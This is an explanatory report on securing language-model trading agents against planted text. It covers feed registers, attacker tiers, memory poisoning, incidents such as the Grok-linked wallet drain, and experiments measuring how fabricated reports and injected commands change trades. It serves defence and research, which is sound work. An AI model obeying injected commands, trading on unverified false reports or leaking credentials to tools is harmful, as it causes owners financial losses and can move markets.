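# Defending language-model trading agents against planted text in news, filings and social feeds

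## How trading agents turn text into orders

A trading agent is a system in which a large language model reads market data and text and decides what to buy, sell or hold. The text arrives through feeds of news, company filings, social posts and output from data services. Anyone who can place text in one of those feeds can try to influence the agent's orders. False text could move markets even before these agents existed.

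At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, a post on the Associated Press's Twitter account, which had nearly two million followers, falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) attributes the hijacking of the account to a group called the Syrian Electronic Army. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 index had lost $136.5 billion in value by Reuters data, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average had dropped 143.5 points, just under one percent, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and the White House press secretary told reporters that the president was fine, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Prices recovered almost as quickly as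 they had fallen, and the S&P 500 ended the day up 1.04 percent.

IBTimes UK's *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets* reports that traders were jolted by AP's name on the post. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the message never appeared on AP's own news wire, which newsrooms around the world use as a source. A trader who checked the wire before selling would not have found the story there.

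### One decision, step by step

Wang and Saxena built a small agent for their experiments, with about 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024. For one stock on one day, the program assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers.

Much of the prompt is numerical. It gives the day's prices and trading volume, along with indicators calculated from past trading. A moving average smooths the price over the last 20, 50, 100 or 200 days. The relative strength index runs from 0 to 100 and measures how one-sided recent price moves have been. The prompt also lists the account's cash, its current holdings and the largest number of shares the agent may order. The news appears in a block of free text. The prompt also includes the operator's rules. The agent should trade with the trend, leaning toward buying when the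 price is above both the 20-day and 50-day averages and toward selling when it is below both. It may hold only one position at a time. A mode setting (aggressive, medium or conservative) determines how clear a case must be before the agent trades.

Wang and Saxena write the whole thing as a function, which in plain words is:

π(market snapshot, text) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

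The action is buy, sell or hold. The agent sells at the take-profit price to collect a gain and at the stop-loss price to limit a loss.

Suppose a stock trades at $104, its 20-day average is $101 and its 50-day average is $98. The account has $10,000 in cash and no shares, and the day's headlines report a new supply contract. The trend rule and the news both support buying. The model returns a short record in JSON, a format that other programs can parse. The record contains an order to buy 60 shares, with a take-profit price of $114 and a stop-loss price of $99, and a sentence or two of reasoning. Software passes the order on. If the price climbs to $114, the trade makes $600. If it falls to $99, the trade loses $300, or more if the price jumps past the stop.

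If a fraud inquiry replaces the supply contract in the text and every number stays the same, the same agent may hold, or stay out of the stock for days. People want this responsiveness from a language model because a moving average takes days to reflect news that can be read in a headline at once. But no step in this design checks whether the contract or the inquiry exists.

### Single calls, teams and attachments

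The agent above makes its decision in one model call. The other common design splits the work among several calls, each with its own role and prompt, though often the same model handles them all. In one arrangement, a news analyst passes a summary to a risk evaluator, which passes an assessment to a trader. In another, three analysts separately study the company's accounts, its price chart and public sentiment, and an aggregator combines their views for the trader. In a third, the analysts debate for a few rounds before the trader acts.

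Team designs dominate recent academic work and have spread beyond it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a companion review of fifteen published designs, reports that the most widely used one has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark. Builders who copy the same few designs tend to end up with the same models and the same news feeds.

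Wang and Saxena expect a single model call to suit ordinary investors better than a team of agents. A team can take minutes and thousands of tokens (the word fragments model providers charge for) to reach one decision, and by then the price has usually absorbed the news. That argument is sound for agents that trade on breaking news, but many agents will do less urgent work. When the brokerage Robinhood opened its platform to agents, an executive said some customers were using them for rebalancing, which can wait an hour (Bloomberg, *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards*, 2026). Retail customers also aren't limited to the cheapest models. In a demonstration described by Roberts in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026), a user could pick OpenAI's low-end GPT-6 Luna, its GPT-6 Sol or Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

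Either design can include add-on components, each of which changes what an attacker can reach. One such component is memory, which stores earlier observations and decisions and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. A false report that enters memory on Monday can still influence a trade on Thursday, after the original post is gone.

Data tools let the model request information while it works instead of relying on what the program included. Agents usually connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for calling tools that other companies publish. Robinhood uses MCP to give an agent dozens of market data sources. In September, Robinhood (2026) announced paid add-ons, including one that tracks emerging narratives in social chatter across thousands of US stocks. A customer who subscribes to it indirectly connects the agent to what strangers post online,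 perhaps without realizing it.

The last attachment is the broker connection, which turns the model's record into a live order. In *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, a review of AI investing, Zhu and Cai (2026) observe that an order connection demonstrates connectivity but does not show that the platform operates safely or invests well.

### Commands and false reports

Planted text is text an attacker places in a feed to change the agent's trades. It comes in two forms that require different defenses.

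Instruction injection, which most of the security literature calls prompt injection, gives the model a command. A mild example would be a line in the comments under an article that asks any AI system processing the page to describe the company favorably. This can work because the model receives the operator's rules and the day's news as one stretch of text and has no guaranteed way to tell which words carry authority. Defenders can look for such commands, since a company has no reason to put instructions for other people's software in a genuine earnings report. They can also try to build the system so that nothing in a feed counts as an instruction.

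Fabricated evidence contains no command. A mild case would be a post falsely reporting that a retailer has delayed opening a warehouse. Wang and Saxena call this information injection. They describe the agent as working under a contract to treat news as evidence and act on it, so an agent that sells on a plausible false report has followed its rules. The AP hoax was of this kind, a false report with no instruction to sell.

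In the warehouse story, the true report of a delay and the false one can be identical word for word, differing only in whether the delay happened. In that case, a filter that examines only wording must pass both or block both. Stripping out the features that make a false report persuasive, such as a named source and a note of urgency, does not help either, because genuine breaking news has them too, and an agent deprived of them would miss real events.

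Wang and Saxena limit this argument to filters that judge a single item by its text alone. It does not cover checking who published the report, searching for independent confirmation or comparing the report with the agent's own market data. The argument is also weaker when fakes are clumsy enough for a filter to tell them from real reports. Within those limits it seems right, and it is consistent with their measurements, in which false reports changed 62 percent of their agent's decisions on average, compared with 14 percent for commands.

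Human traders face the same difficulty, as events in 2013 showed. But a person who sees an alarming headline may hesitate, look for a second source or be away from their desk. Those delays are a crude defense, which an owner loses by delegating the decision to an agent.

The two forms can overlap. One family of texts in Wang and Saxena's experiments gives a few favorable facts about a company and also tells the agent to consider nothing else. They count these texts as information injection, but another team could reasonably assign them to the other form because half of each text is a command. The two teams' averages for each form would then differ even if their agents behaved identically.

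### What researchers measure

The main score is the attack success rate, the share of attacked decisions that change. Wang and Saxena first run their agent on genuine text, with the model's randomness setting at zero, and record the decision. They then add the planted text, run the agent several more times and count the runs in which the action or the number of shares differs from the recorded decision. If that decision was to hold the stock and seven of ten attacked runs produce a different one, the rate is 70 percent. Other studies use a stricter test that counts only changes to the decision the attacker wanted, which gives lower rates for the same behavior.

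Counting only changed decisions can miss attacks that deceived the agent. If an agent was about to sell anyway, a false report meant to make it sell counts as a failed attack, even if the agent fully believed it. A low success rate can therefore reflect what the agent already planned to do more than its resistance to false reports.

A defense should also be scored on its false-positive rate, the share of genuine reports or normal decisions that it wrongly blocks or alters. A filter that holds back 10 of 200 genuine headlines has a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The attack success rate is not enough on its own, because a filter that blocks every headline stops every attack through the news but leaves the agent with no news.

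Researchers usually estimate the damage in money with a backtest, which replays a strategy on historical prices as if the agent had been trading at the time. A careful backtest lets the agent use only information available before each order. Even then, the result can overstate the strategy's performance. Zhu and Cai list several reasons: the language model may have learned in training what happened next, the researcher may have tried many versions and reported the best, and the simulation may leave out trading costs or the effect of the orders on the price. They found few audited records of agents trading live money. The missing price effect also matters when simulating attacks, because historical prices stay the same even if a thousand agents sell at once.

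Backtests commonly report drawdown, the fall from an account's highest value to a later low, alongside profit. The maximum drawdown is the largest such fall in the period. An account that starts at $10,000, rises to $12,000, falls to $9,000 and finishes at $11,000 has gained 10 percent with a maximum drawdown of 25 percent. An attack can cause much deeper losses during the period even when the final balance looks acceptable.

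People can profit from planting bad news by short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. If the price has fallen, the difference is profit. False good news benefits someone who already owns the stock and can sell it at a higher price.

### How far deployment has gone

Robinhood launched agent trading as a beta on 27 May 2026, at first only for equities (Robinhood, 2026). Customers linked their own agent to a separate account and chose how much money to put in it. The Information reported that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, that many of those who opened one were treating it as an experiment, and that some used their agents mainly for research rather than to place trades.

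By 29 September the count had passed 150,000. Robinhood also said that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Using a tool can mean looking up a price, so this is not the number of trades, although it has since been repeated as a number of transactions. On the same day, the company announced agents built into its own app, which require no technical setup. It also announced Loops, a feature that lets customers give an agent a standing instruction to carry out repeatedly, including overnight. Customers can require their approval for each trade, but if they don't, an agent may read a false headline and trade on it while they are asleep.

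Interactive Brokers also issued a release on 1 June 2026 about bringing AI into client portfolios, with the client in control. Public.com announced AI agents for customers' portfolios in a 2026 release, and claims it was the first brokerage to do so. Wang and Saxena cite both releases. Roberts lists Public, eToro and Coinbase among the firms that let users connect agents through MCP.

Agent accounts still hold small sums. On Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that the in-app agents were running and that customers held more than $250 million in agent accounts, according to a Chinese-language transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about $1,700 per account, based on the number of accounts in September. The platform as a whole held close to $400 billion.

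## Listing the feeds and who can write to them

An owner defending a trading agent can start by listing every source of text that reaches it, with one row per source. Each row records who can write to the source, what anyone checks before the text arrives, and what the agent can do after reading it.

A hypothetical retail agent trades a $10,000 account. Each morning it reviews its stocks using a news service and company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A paid tool sends it a summary of the discussion on Reddit. A sudden jump in posts on X about one of its stocks triggers an immediate decision. After every decision, it saves a few notes to its memory.

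| Feed | Who can write to it | Check on entry | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| News service | Reporters and editors; companies, through the press releases it carries | Editors review articles. For a press release, the service checks the sender's account but rarely the claims | An order at the morning review; a memory note |
| SEC filings | Companies, their insiders and anyone holding their filing credentials | The filing system checks the login and the format, not the truth of the text | An order at the morning review; a memory note |
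| X | Anyone with an account, or with control of someone else's | No check on accuracy before publication | An immediate order, day or night; a memory note |
| Reddit, through the summary tool | Anyone with an account; the company that runs the tool | Moderators remove some posts, often after they appear. Nobody checks the summary | An order at the morning review; a memory note |
| Memory | The agent, drawing on any row above; anyone who can open the file | None | Influence on every later order |

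The table shows that this agent reacts fastest to the feed with the fewest checks, a weakness that has little to do with language models. Its owner could let a burst of posts on X start a news search and leave any trade order to the morning review.

The second column takes the most thought, because whoever delivers a text often did not write it. A hoax that one person posts on X can appear in the Reddit summary an hour later, and then in a news story about the price drop it caused, which puts the same claim in three rows.

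Some text that reaches the model comes from sources that don't look like feeds. Wang and Saxena read the code of FinRobot, an open-source design, and found that when an SEC filing fails to download, the model receives an error message containing the owner's access token for the data service. Error messages, tool descriptions, replies from other agents and the operator's own control panel belong in the register.

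### Attackers, from least access to most

The weakest attacker can only post from a public account. Wang and Saxena built their attack experiments around this attacker, who cannot see the agent's prompt, does not know which model it runs and cannot break into a major news outlet. They also assume that the attacker has no capital and no broker, which keeps the experiment simple but rules out the obvious way to profit. A real poster with an ordinary brokerage account could take a position in the stock before publishing.

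Publishing articles takes more work, but the effect lasts longer. Crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, gather articles into collections that agents search for background on a company. In one experiment that Wang and Saxena cite, articles written by a language model and added to such a collection shifted the predictions of forecasting systems that searched it. In another, five crafted passages per question made a search-based system return the attacker's answer 90 percent of the time, even among millions of texts. That attacker could already place passages in the collection and had tailored them to a known question, so an outsider would probably succeed less often. An attacker can buy or short a stock and wait for agents to find the articles. The natural target is a small company with little press coverage, since a handful of articles may be most of what an agent finds.

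Someone who runs a website, or has broken into it, can alter a page's markup (the code behind what a browser displays) so that software reads different text from what people see. The visible article can be entirely accurate, so readers have nothing to report and the false text may stay up for a long time. A company could do this on its own investor page to win favorable treatment from agents while showing human visitors legally acceptable text.

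An attacker who controls a data tool can falsify numbers as well as words. If the agent checks an alarming report against recent prices from the same tool, the attacker can make the two agree. The attacker can also send false data only to selected customers, which leaves no public trace. They can see which stocks customers' agents look up and trade ahead of them. Stealing login credentials may be even simpler. According to Wang and Saxena, researchers have shown that tools connected through MCP can lead a model to give them up. To do any of this, the attacker must first persuade agents' owners to install a tool or break into a company whose tool they already use.

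An attacker who can write to the agent's memory has the most lasting influence. They can tilt many decisions slightly in one direction and trade against them over weeks. Wang and Saxena point out that the resulting losses look like ordinary market noise, which delays discovery.

This order ranks each position by how hard it is to reach, not by how much harm it allows. False posts alone changed most of the decisions in Wang and Saxena's experiments, and far more people can post than can take over a data service. An attacker who can only post may also reach the agent's memory indirectly, because the agent takes notes on what it reads.

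### How false text gets into memory

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Text hidden from human visitors names a firm as the official provider of emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. When the user's flight is canceled a month later, the assistant recommends that firm.

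A trading agent could make the same mistake even without hidden text. Suppose a Reddit post falsely reports that a small drugmaker's main supplier has stopped deliveries. The agent does not trade on it but saves a note about supply problems. Moderators delete the post that evening. Two weeks later the company reports slightly weak sales, and the agent retrieves its note, sees what looks like a pattern and sells. If the note doesn't record its source, nothing in the prompt shows that the supply claim came from an anonymous post.

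The best-known measurement of memory poisoning comes from MINJA, an attack presented at NeurIPS in 2025. The attacker has no access to the memory store and only sends the agent ordinary-looking queries. Across three small models, more than 95 percent of attempts planted a false record, and more than 70 percent of attacks succeeded. According to TechRadar, a later study of agents handling health records described MINJA's test conditions as idealized. The attack works only if the agent answers the attacker and later uses the same memory when serving the victim. A retail trading agent that answers only its owner is not exposed to this attack, so an attacker is more likely to reach it through its feeds.

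Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its origin, the type of source, whether the user confirmed it and a risk score. Wording meant to shape future behavior raises the score, as does a contact or website the agent has never seen before. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the system holds the new one until the user decides. The risk score and the contradiction check work better against planted commands and false payment details than against false news, because a fabricated report of a supplier problem contains no instruction and may not contradict anything the agent has stored. For a trading agent, the record of origin is the most useful part of the proposal, because it lets the agent discount a note from an anonymous post whenever it retrieves that note.

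Wang and Saxena recommend a stricter arrangement in which uncertain items go into a separate quarantine memory, and the agent checks them again before treating them as knowledge. They would also bar any single event from creating a lasting instruction.

### What an attack costs and what it pays

Writing a false item with a language model costs less than a cent, by Wang and Saxena's estimate, and posting it costs almost nothing. Each agent in their backtest had $10,000 of its own and could borrow as much again. One false bullish item led an agent to place orders worth about $16,000. If a thousand such agents read the same post, their orders would total about $16 million, at no extra cost to the attacker.

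An attacker can reach these agents without finding them, because they share sources. Of the fifteen published designs in Wang and Saxena's review, fourteen read news and twelve read company filings. Twelve of the fifteen, as published, run on models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, so text that works on one has a good chance of working on others.

Order flow is not profit, however. To collect anything, the attacker needs a position in the stock and a price that moves. Economists use the Greek letter λ (lambda) for the change in price per share of net buying or selling. If an attacker has shorted S shares, and each of N agents then sells q shares, a rough estimate of the gain is:

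gain ≈ S × λ × N × q

Suppose the attacker shorts 1,000 shares of a thinly traded $20 stock, each agent sells 200 shares, and every share sold lowers the price by a thousandth of a cent. One agent moves the price by a fifth of a cent, and the attacker makes $2. With 300 agents, the price falls 60 cents and the attacker makes $600 from the same post. This calculation ignores fees and traders who buy as the price falls, both of which would reduce the gain. It also assumes that λ stays constant, but a rush of orders within a few seconds can move the price more than the formula predicts.

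Wang and Saxena estimate that trading ahead of the agents could earn roughly $10 per agent, or $10,000 for a thousand. They measured the orders in their backtest but calculated the profit from a coarse assumption about λ in a thinly traded stock. The profit would be smaller in a large company's stock.

An attacker can reach additional victims with the same post, but each additional stock needs its own post because an agent usually ignores news about a different company. An attacker who shorts the stock also leaves a record at a broker, and regulators already treat false posts that move prices as market manipulation. Those risks probably deter more people than the cost of posting does. They are a weaker deterrent to attackers who are anonymous, are in another country or only want to cause damage.

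### What fifteen published designs check

In their review, FARSIGHT, Wang and Saxena asked whether the designers of trading agents had planned for such attackers. They began with 127 papers published between 2023 and early 2026. Two reviewers discarded 87 based on titles and abstracts and read the other 40 in full. They then excluded 25 that did not describe an agent making its own decisions, such as surveys and benchmarks, which left 15 designs.

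Two raters then independently scored each design using a shared codebook. It covers nine topics, four on how a design handles market stress and five on security. For each topic, the raters looked for specific features in the paper and used fixed rules to give full, partial or no credit. Their scores matched on 126 of 135 ratings, and they settled the rest by discussion.

To earn full credit for protection against false information, a design had to record where each item came from, including some form of authentication, and require at least two independent sources before trading on a market-moving claim. None of the fifteen papers described either feature.

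Seven designs received no credit and eight received partial credit. Six of those eight earned it by combining several analyses through voting, ranking, debate or a learned policy, and the other two used curated or simulated inputs. Partial credit for voting seems generous if it is meant to measure protection against planted text, since analysts who all read the same false headline can all accept it.

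A low score means that the paper did not describe a control, but a running system may still have one. The review therefore also examined the code of the seven designs with an official release. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, read each release three times in separate sessions and cited the lines behind each judgment. A pattern-matching script searched for critical functions such as order submission, and another Claude model then confirmed the main claims against the code. Nobody ran the software, so the audit could miss behavior that appears only when it runs.

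None of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss, a position limit or a cap on total losses outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, the model fills in a stop-loss field, but no other code acts on it. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its release contains neither. These gaps are less surprising given that the releases are research prototypes that produce decisions or run backtests and can't place orders. They become dangerous when someone connects a release to a brokerage account and assumes it includes the risk controls described in the paper.

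Four releases save memory or search collections to disk and reuse them without checking their contents. Two of these use a file format that can run code when loaded, so someone who tampers with a memory file could take over the program. In TradingAgents, planted text that reaches the decision log can look like an earlier decision and the lesson the agent drew from it.

ContestTrade and FinRobot also run model-written code directly on the owner's computer, without a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to the machine). Since the same model reads news and social posts, a planted command could reach the owner's files and passwords as well as cause a bad trade. An owner who uses either release should add a row for this to the register and list the whole computer in the last column.

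### Incidents against live agents

On 18 March 2025, AIXBT, an automated account that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes a maintainer who blamed malicious prompting of the bot's "simulation wallet". In Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, a person affiliated with the project said that an intruder had entered a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, and denied that anyone had tricked the agent. The bot's account posted that it "got baited", but gave the wrong amount for the loss. The developers had a reason to play down a flaw in their agent, but their explanation is specific and fits the maintainer's statement, since the intruder could have entered the prompts through the dashboard. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) also records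 both the dashboard access and the malicious prompts. On that reading, the attacker wrote to the operator's control panel, which a register of news and social feeds would not include. Protos calls AIXBT a trading agent, but the ether was lost through a wallet transfer rather than a trade.

In May 2026 an attacker used a public post on X to take about 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that answers users on X. The post contained an encoded message. Grok reportedly decoded it in a public reply, and Bankrbot, a separate program that carries out cryptocurrency transactions, treated the reply as a command. This too was a transfer rather than a trade. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, as do press reports collected by the AI Incident Database. TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse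 code to trick Grok* reports that most of the money was returned. For *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, CryptoSlate could not examine the original post, which had disappeared, so its exact wording is uncertain. A register of Bankrbot's feeds would need a row for Grok's replies, with everyone who can get Grok to answer them listed in the second column.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that set similar traps on live websites, both found by the security company Zscaler. One site posed as software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 license key by paying the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler sent its own test agent to the site with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and carried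 hidden text telling agents to treat it as the authoritative version. Two models rated the fake as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did once the testers supplied the genuine site. Neither campaign tried to make an agent buy or sell a stock.

Attackers have good reason to start with payments, because a transfer delivers the money directly, while a manipulated trade pays only if the attacker holds a position and the price moves far enough. A transfer to a stranger is also easy to notice afterward, whereas an agent that sells a stock on a false report leaves its owner with what looks like an ordinary loss. The lack of trading cases among these incidents is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried to manipulate trading agents.

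## What planted text does to trading decisions

None of those incidents involved a stock order, so the evidence on how planted text changes trades comes from experiments.

### False reports against commands

Wang and Saxena tested their small GPT-4o-mini agent on 15 US stocks, including Apple, Exxon Mobil and the optical-equipment maker Lumentum. With only genuine text, the agent planned to buy five of the stocks and not trade the other ten, and its decisions never changed in 150 runs. The researchers then wrote 25 false reports and 20 commands, added them one at a time, and tested each on every stock ten times. This took 3,750 runs for the false reports and 3,000 for the commands. Follow-up tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions.

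| Planted text | Technique | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| False report | One concrete event | 79.1% |
| False report | Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| False report | Several supposed sources that agree | 61.6% |
| False report | A few selected facts, with a command to consider nothing else | 52.5% |
| False report | Talk of a shift in mood, without facts | 50.7% |
| **All false reports** | | **61.7%** |
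| Command | Claims a role or authority | 22.8% |
| Command | Tries to replace the agent's instructions | 16.9% |
| Command | Tries to get around the trading rules | 8.9% |
| Command | Tries to misuse tools | 6.7% |
| **All commands** | | **13.8%** |

Two of the reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. One concerned a chief executive's arrest, and the other a finance chief who had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue.

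The gap between the averages for false reports and commands depends slightly on which techniques are counted and how they are classified. This agent has no tools, so commands to misuse them could not work as intended, and leaving them out raises the average for commands to 16.2 percent. If the technique that mixes selected facts with a command is classified as a command, the averages are about 64 percent for false reports and 22 percent for commands, which is still a large gap.

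The effect of commands also varied widely by stock. Commands changed more than half of the decisions on Amazon and on the cloud company Nebius, but none on Apple, Lumentum, Micron or SanDisk. The agent's prompt was the same each time, so the market data probably made some decisions easier to change than others.

The 3,750 runs are closer to 375 separate tests, because the ten repetitions of each test used a randomness setting close to zero and were nearly identical. All the runs also used data from a single trading day. This is enough evidence to establish a gap of this size for this agent, but other agents may behave differently.

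Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found no statistically significant gap between the effects of fabricated news and planted commands. They attacked a team of agents running on GPT-4.1 that traded Bitcoin and four large US stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. One test replaced a tenth of the news articles with fabricated ones, and another added commands to a tenth of the Reddit posts. The fabricated articles moved 19 to 22 percent of decisions to the action the attacker wanted, and the commands moved 24 to 30 percent. This result is a good reason not to treat commands as a minor threat to a trading agent, as an owner who saw only Wang and Saxena's averages might.

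### What the agent was already planning

The effect of a false report depends heavily on what the agent would have done without it. In Wang and Saxena's main test, invented indicators changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent had planned no trade, but only 12 percent when it had planned to buy. They attribute the low figure to the real indicators in the prompt, which already supported buying. The 12 percent is weak evidence that the agent resisted the invented indicators, because these were also favorable and gave an agent that was about to buy little reason to change its decision.

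Planted reports of a concrete event changed 69 percent of decisions when the agent had planned no trade and every decision when it had planned to buy. An agent can respond to bad news by cancelling a planned purchase, but one with no shares and no planned trade may still do nothing.

A second test showed the same pattern. The researchers wrote 22 fake reports of the kinds of events known to move prices and ran each one three times per stock. Reports of regulatory and legal events changed 67 percent of decisions, and reports about executives, insiders and short sellers changed 64 percent. The figure was 58 percent for takeovers, buybacks and other corporate actions, 54 percent for unusual trading activity, 49 percent for economic data and 46 percent for earnings news. Vague talk about a stock's rise or decline changed only 26 percent.

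These categories are only a rough guide, because effects varied widely within them. In the regulatory group, a rumor about export controls changed 87 percent of decisions and one about an SEC investigation changed 29 percent. False good news changed more decisions than false bad news in every matched pair. For example, a report of strong earnings changed 71 percent of decisions, and a report of weak earnings changed 22 percent. The agent owned no shares in this test, so false bad news often left it still holding none, and the researchers counted the attack as a failure.

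When a decision changed, it usually favored the attacker. Of 543 changed decisions, 474 matched the action the planted report was meant to cause. In another 60, the agent canceled a planned purchase after bad news, which also helps an attacker who wants the price to fall. The remaining nine went against the attacker's aim.

A separate test varied the agent's holdings. Planted text changed 58 percent of the agent's decisions when it held no position and none when it owned the stock, whether at a profit or a loss. Wang and Saxena warn against reading this as resistance, because the agent had already decided to sell in every case where it owned the stock.

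Planted text changed 70 percent of decisions when the operator set the agent to aggressive mode, 55 percent in medium and 28 percent in conservative. In conservative mode, it changed no decisions on the three stocks in which the agent planned no trade, but 70 percent of decisions on the two it planned to buy.

### Crowded feeds and credible wording

Wang and Saxena tested whether a false report loses its effect in a busy feed by adding 12, 60, 120 or 240 other headlines in tests on three stocks. The planted report changed the decision every time. The added headlines repeated 12 synthetic items about the wider economy, none of which mentioned the company. The experiment shows that unrelated news does not stop a dramatic claim from changing decisions, but it did not test what happens when genuine reporters contradict the claim.

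The researchers also tested which features make a false report effective. They paired each of five reports with a single stock, changed one feature of the wording at a time, and ran each version five times. For the report of an arrest, removing either the named source or the note of urgency cut the success rate from 100 percent to zero. Describing the report as unconfirmed reduced success by 60 to 80 percent. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself.

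This is the weakest part of the study. The drop to zero comes from one report on one stock, and with randomness so low, five runs add little to a single run. One of the edits also removed a mention of a trading halt, which is news in its own right, so that version made a weaker claim as well as a less credible one.

In another respect, the study probably understates the danger. The main tests put each planted item under a label that marked it as adversarial, which no real attacker would do. In a later test on three stocks, the share of changed actions rose from 34 percent with labeled items to 60 percent when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed.

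### Newer models and old hoaxes

Models newer than GPT-4o-mini might be harder to fool. For their FARSIGHT review, Wang and Saxena tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil. The prompt showed recent prices and the position's profit or loss. In half of the cases, it also included an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounting.

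Luna sold in 77 percent of the cases with the headline, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them. They nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, while the other two sometimes sold after the price fell.

A rumor of an SEC investigation was one of the least effective reports against the older agent, at 29 percent. The models and prompts differ, but the most likely explanation for the difference is that the newer agents owned shares they could sell. Their response also suggests that the earlier study's result of zero for existing positions was due to that agent's plans and would not hold for other agents that own shares.

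Luna and DeepSeek sold in response to more than one story. In a smaller test, the researchers gave them a report of either a lowered profit forecast or a chief executive's resignation. They also tried a prompt modeled on team designs, with analysts' summaries and a risk manager who urged caution. For every combination of headline and prompt, Luna sold in at least 20 of 27 cases and DeepSeek in at least 25.

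The researchers then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything in every run when given a version of that release. On the 2013 AP post, with the president's name removed, DeepSeek sold in 99 percent of runs and Gemini in 96 percent. On a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek sold in 99 percent and Gemini in 90 percent. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on those two hoaxes, and 307 of them included a note that the item needed confirmation. On a 2022 post from a fake Eli Lilly account, Gemini sold in 97 percent of runs, DeepSeek in 25 percent and Luna in none.

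Luna required confirmation of an explosion before selling, but it sold on a press release and usually sold on a headline with no source. Testing it only on the two explosion hoaxes would therefore give a misleadingly good result.

Replaying a famous hoax can also understate the risk from new ones. When the AP post kept Barack Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of runs, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the post a hoax. With only that name changed, it sold in 96 percent. Gemini seems to have recognized the event from its training data, which would not help against a new hoax.

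### Small edits, fake news and false prices

Small edits to genuine news can change a trading agent's decisions. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made edits such as changing a figure, a cause or the tone. Their program kept only versions that stayed close to the original and got past a detector, and it favored the kinds of edit that had changed the agent's decisions before. Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023, the attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67 percent).

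That attacker had more access than someone who can only post, because the program also wrote into the agent's own instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. Without that step, the attack changed 14 decisions. Three general-purpose methods that the researchers adapted for comparison changed 9, 10 and 13. With so few decisions, the ranking of the methods depends on a handful of days.

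Getting the agent to retrieve planted text was not enough to change its trades. Under the full attack, planted items made up 69 percent of what the agent retrieved. One comparison method reached 73 percent but changed the fewest decisions.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) looked at the effect on a whole portfolio. They gave two kinds of agent $5,000 each and let them trade about 100 large Nasdaq stocks over one October, without fees. The adaptive agent chooses its tools and steps as it goes, while the procedural agent follows a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. In the fake-news test, the researchers invented crises and breakthroughs but left the prices unchanged.

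| Agent and news | Return | Maximum drawdown | Largest share in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no added news | 7.8% | 2.3% | 39% |
| Adaptive, genuine news added | 11.6% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Adaptive, fake news added | 5.3% | 4.9% | 77% |
| Procedural, fake news added | 5.8% | 1.0% | 19% |

Fake news left the adaptive agent with less than half the return it made on genuine news. The agent put most of its money into one stock even on genuine news, so the attack did not cause that concentration, but it did determine which stock the agent bought.

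The procedural agent kept its positions small and had a shallow drawdown. Yan and colleagues describe its 5.8 percent return as close to its result without an attack, but in their other experiments the same type of agent earned only about 1 percent on clean data. Either the set-ups differed or the agent did better with fake news than without it. A single month is too short to tell whether such an improvement was more than luck.

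In another test, the researchers replaced the adaptive agent's price and news tools with versions they controlled. The tools returned correct data until a chosen date, then showed false drops of about 60 percent in both Microsoft and Apple. The agent treated this as a bargain and spent 78 percent of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the false prices recovered, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it reasoned as if it still owned the Apple shares, and it made no trade. The researchers report no return for this test, but they show that the agent's valuation of its portfolio drifted from the real value.

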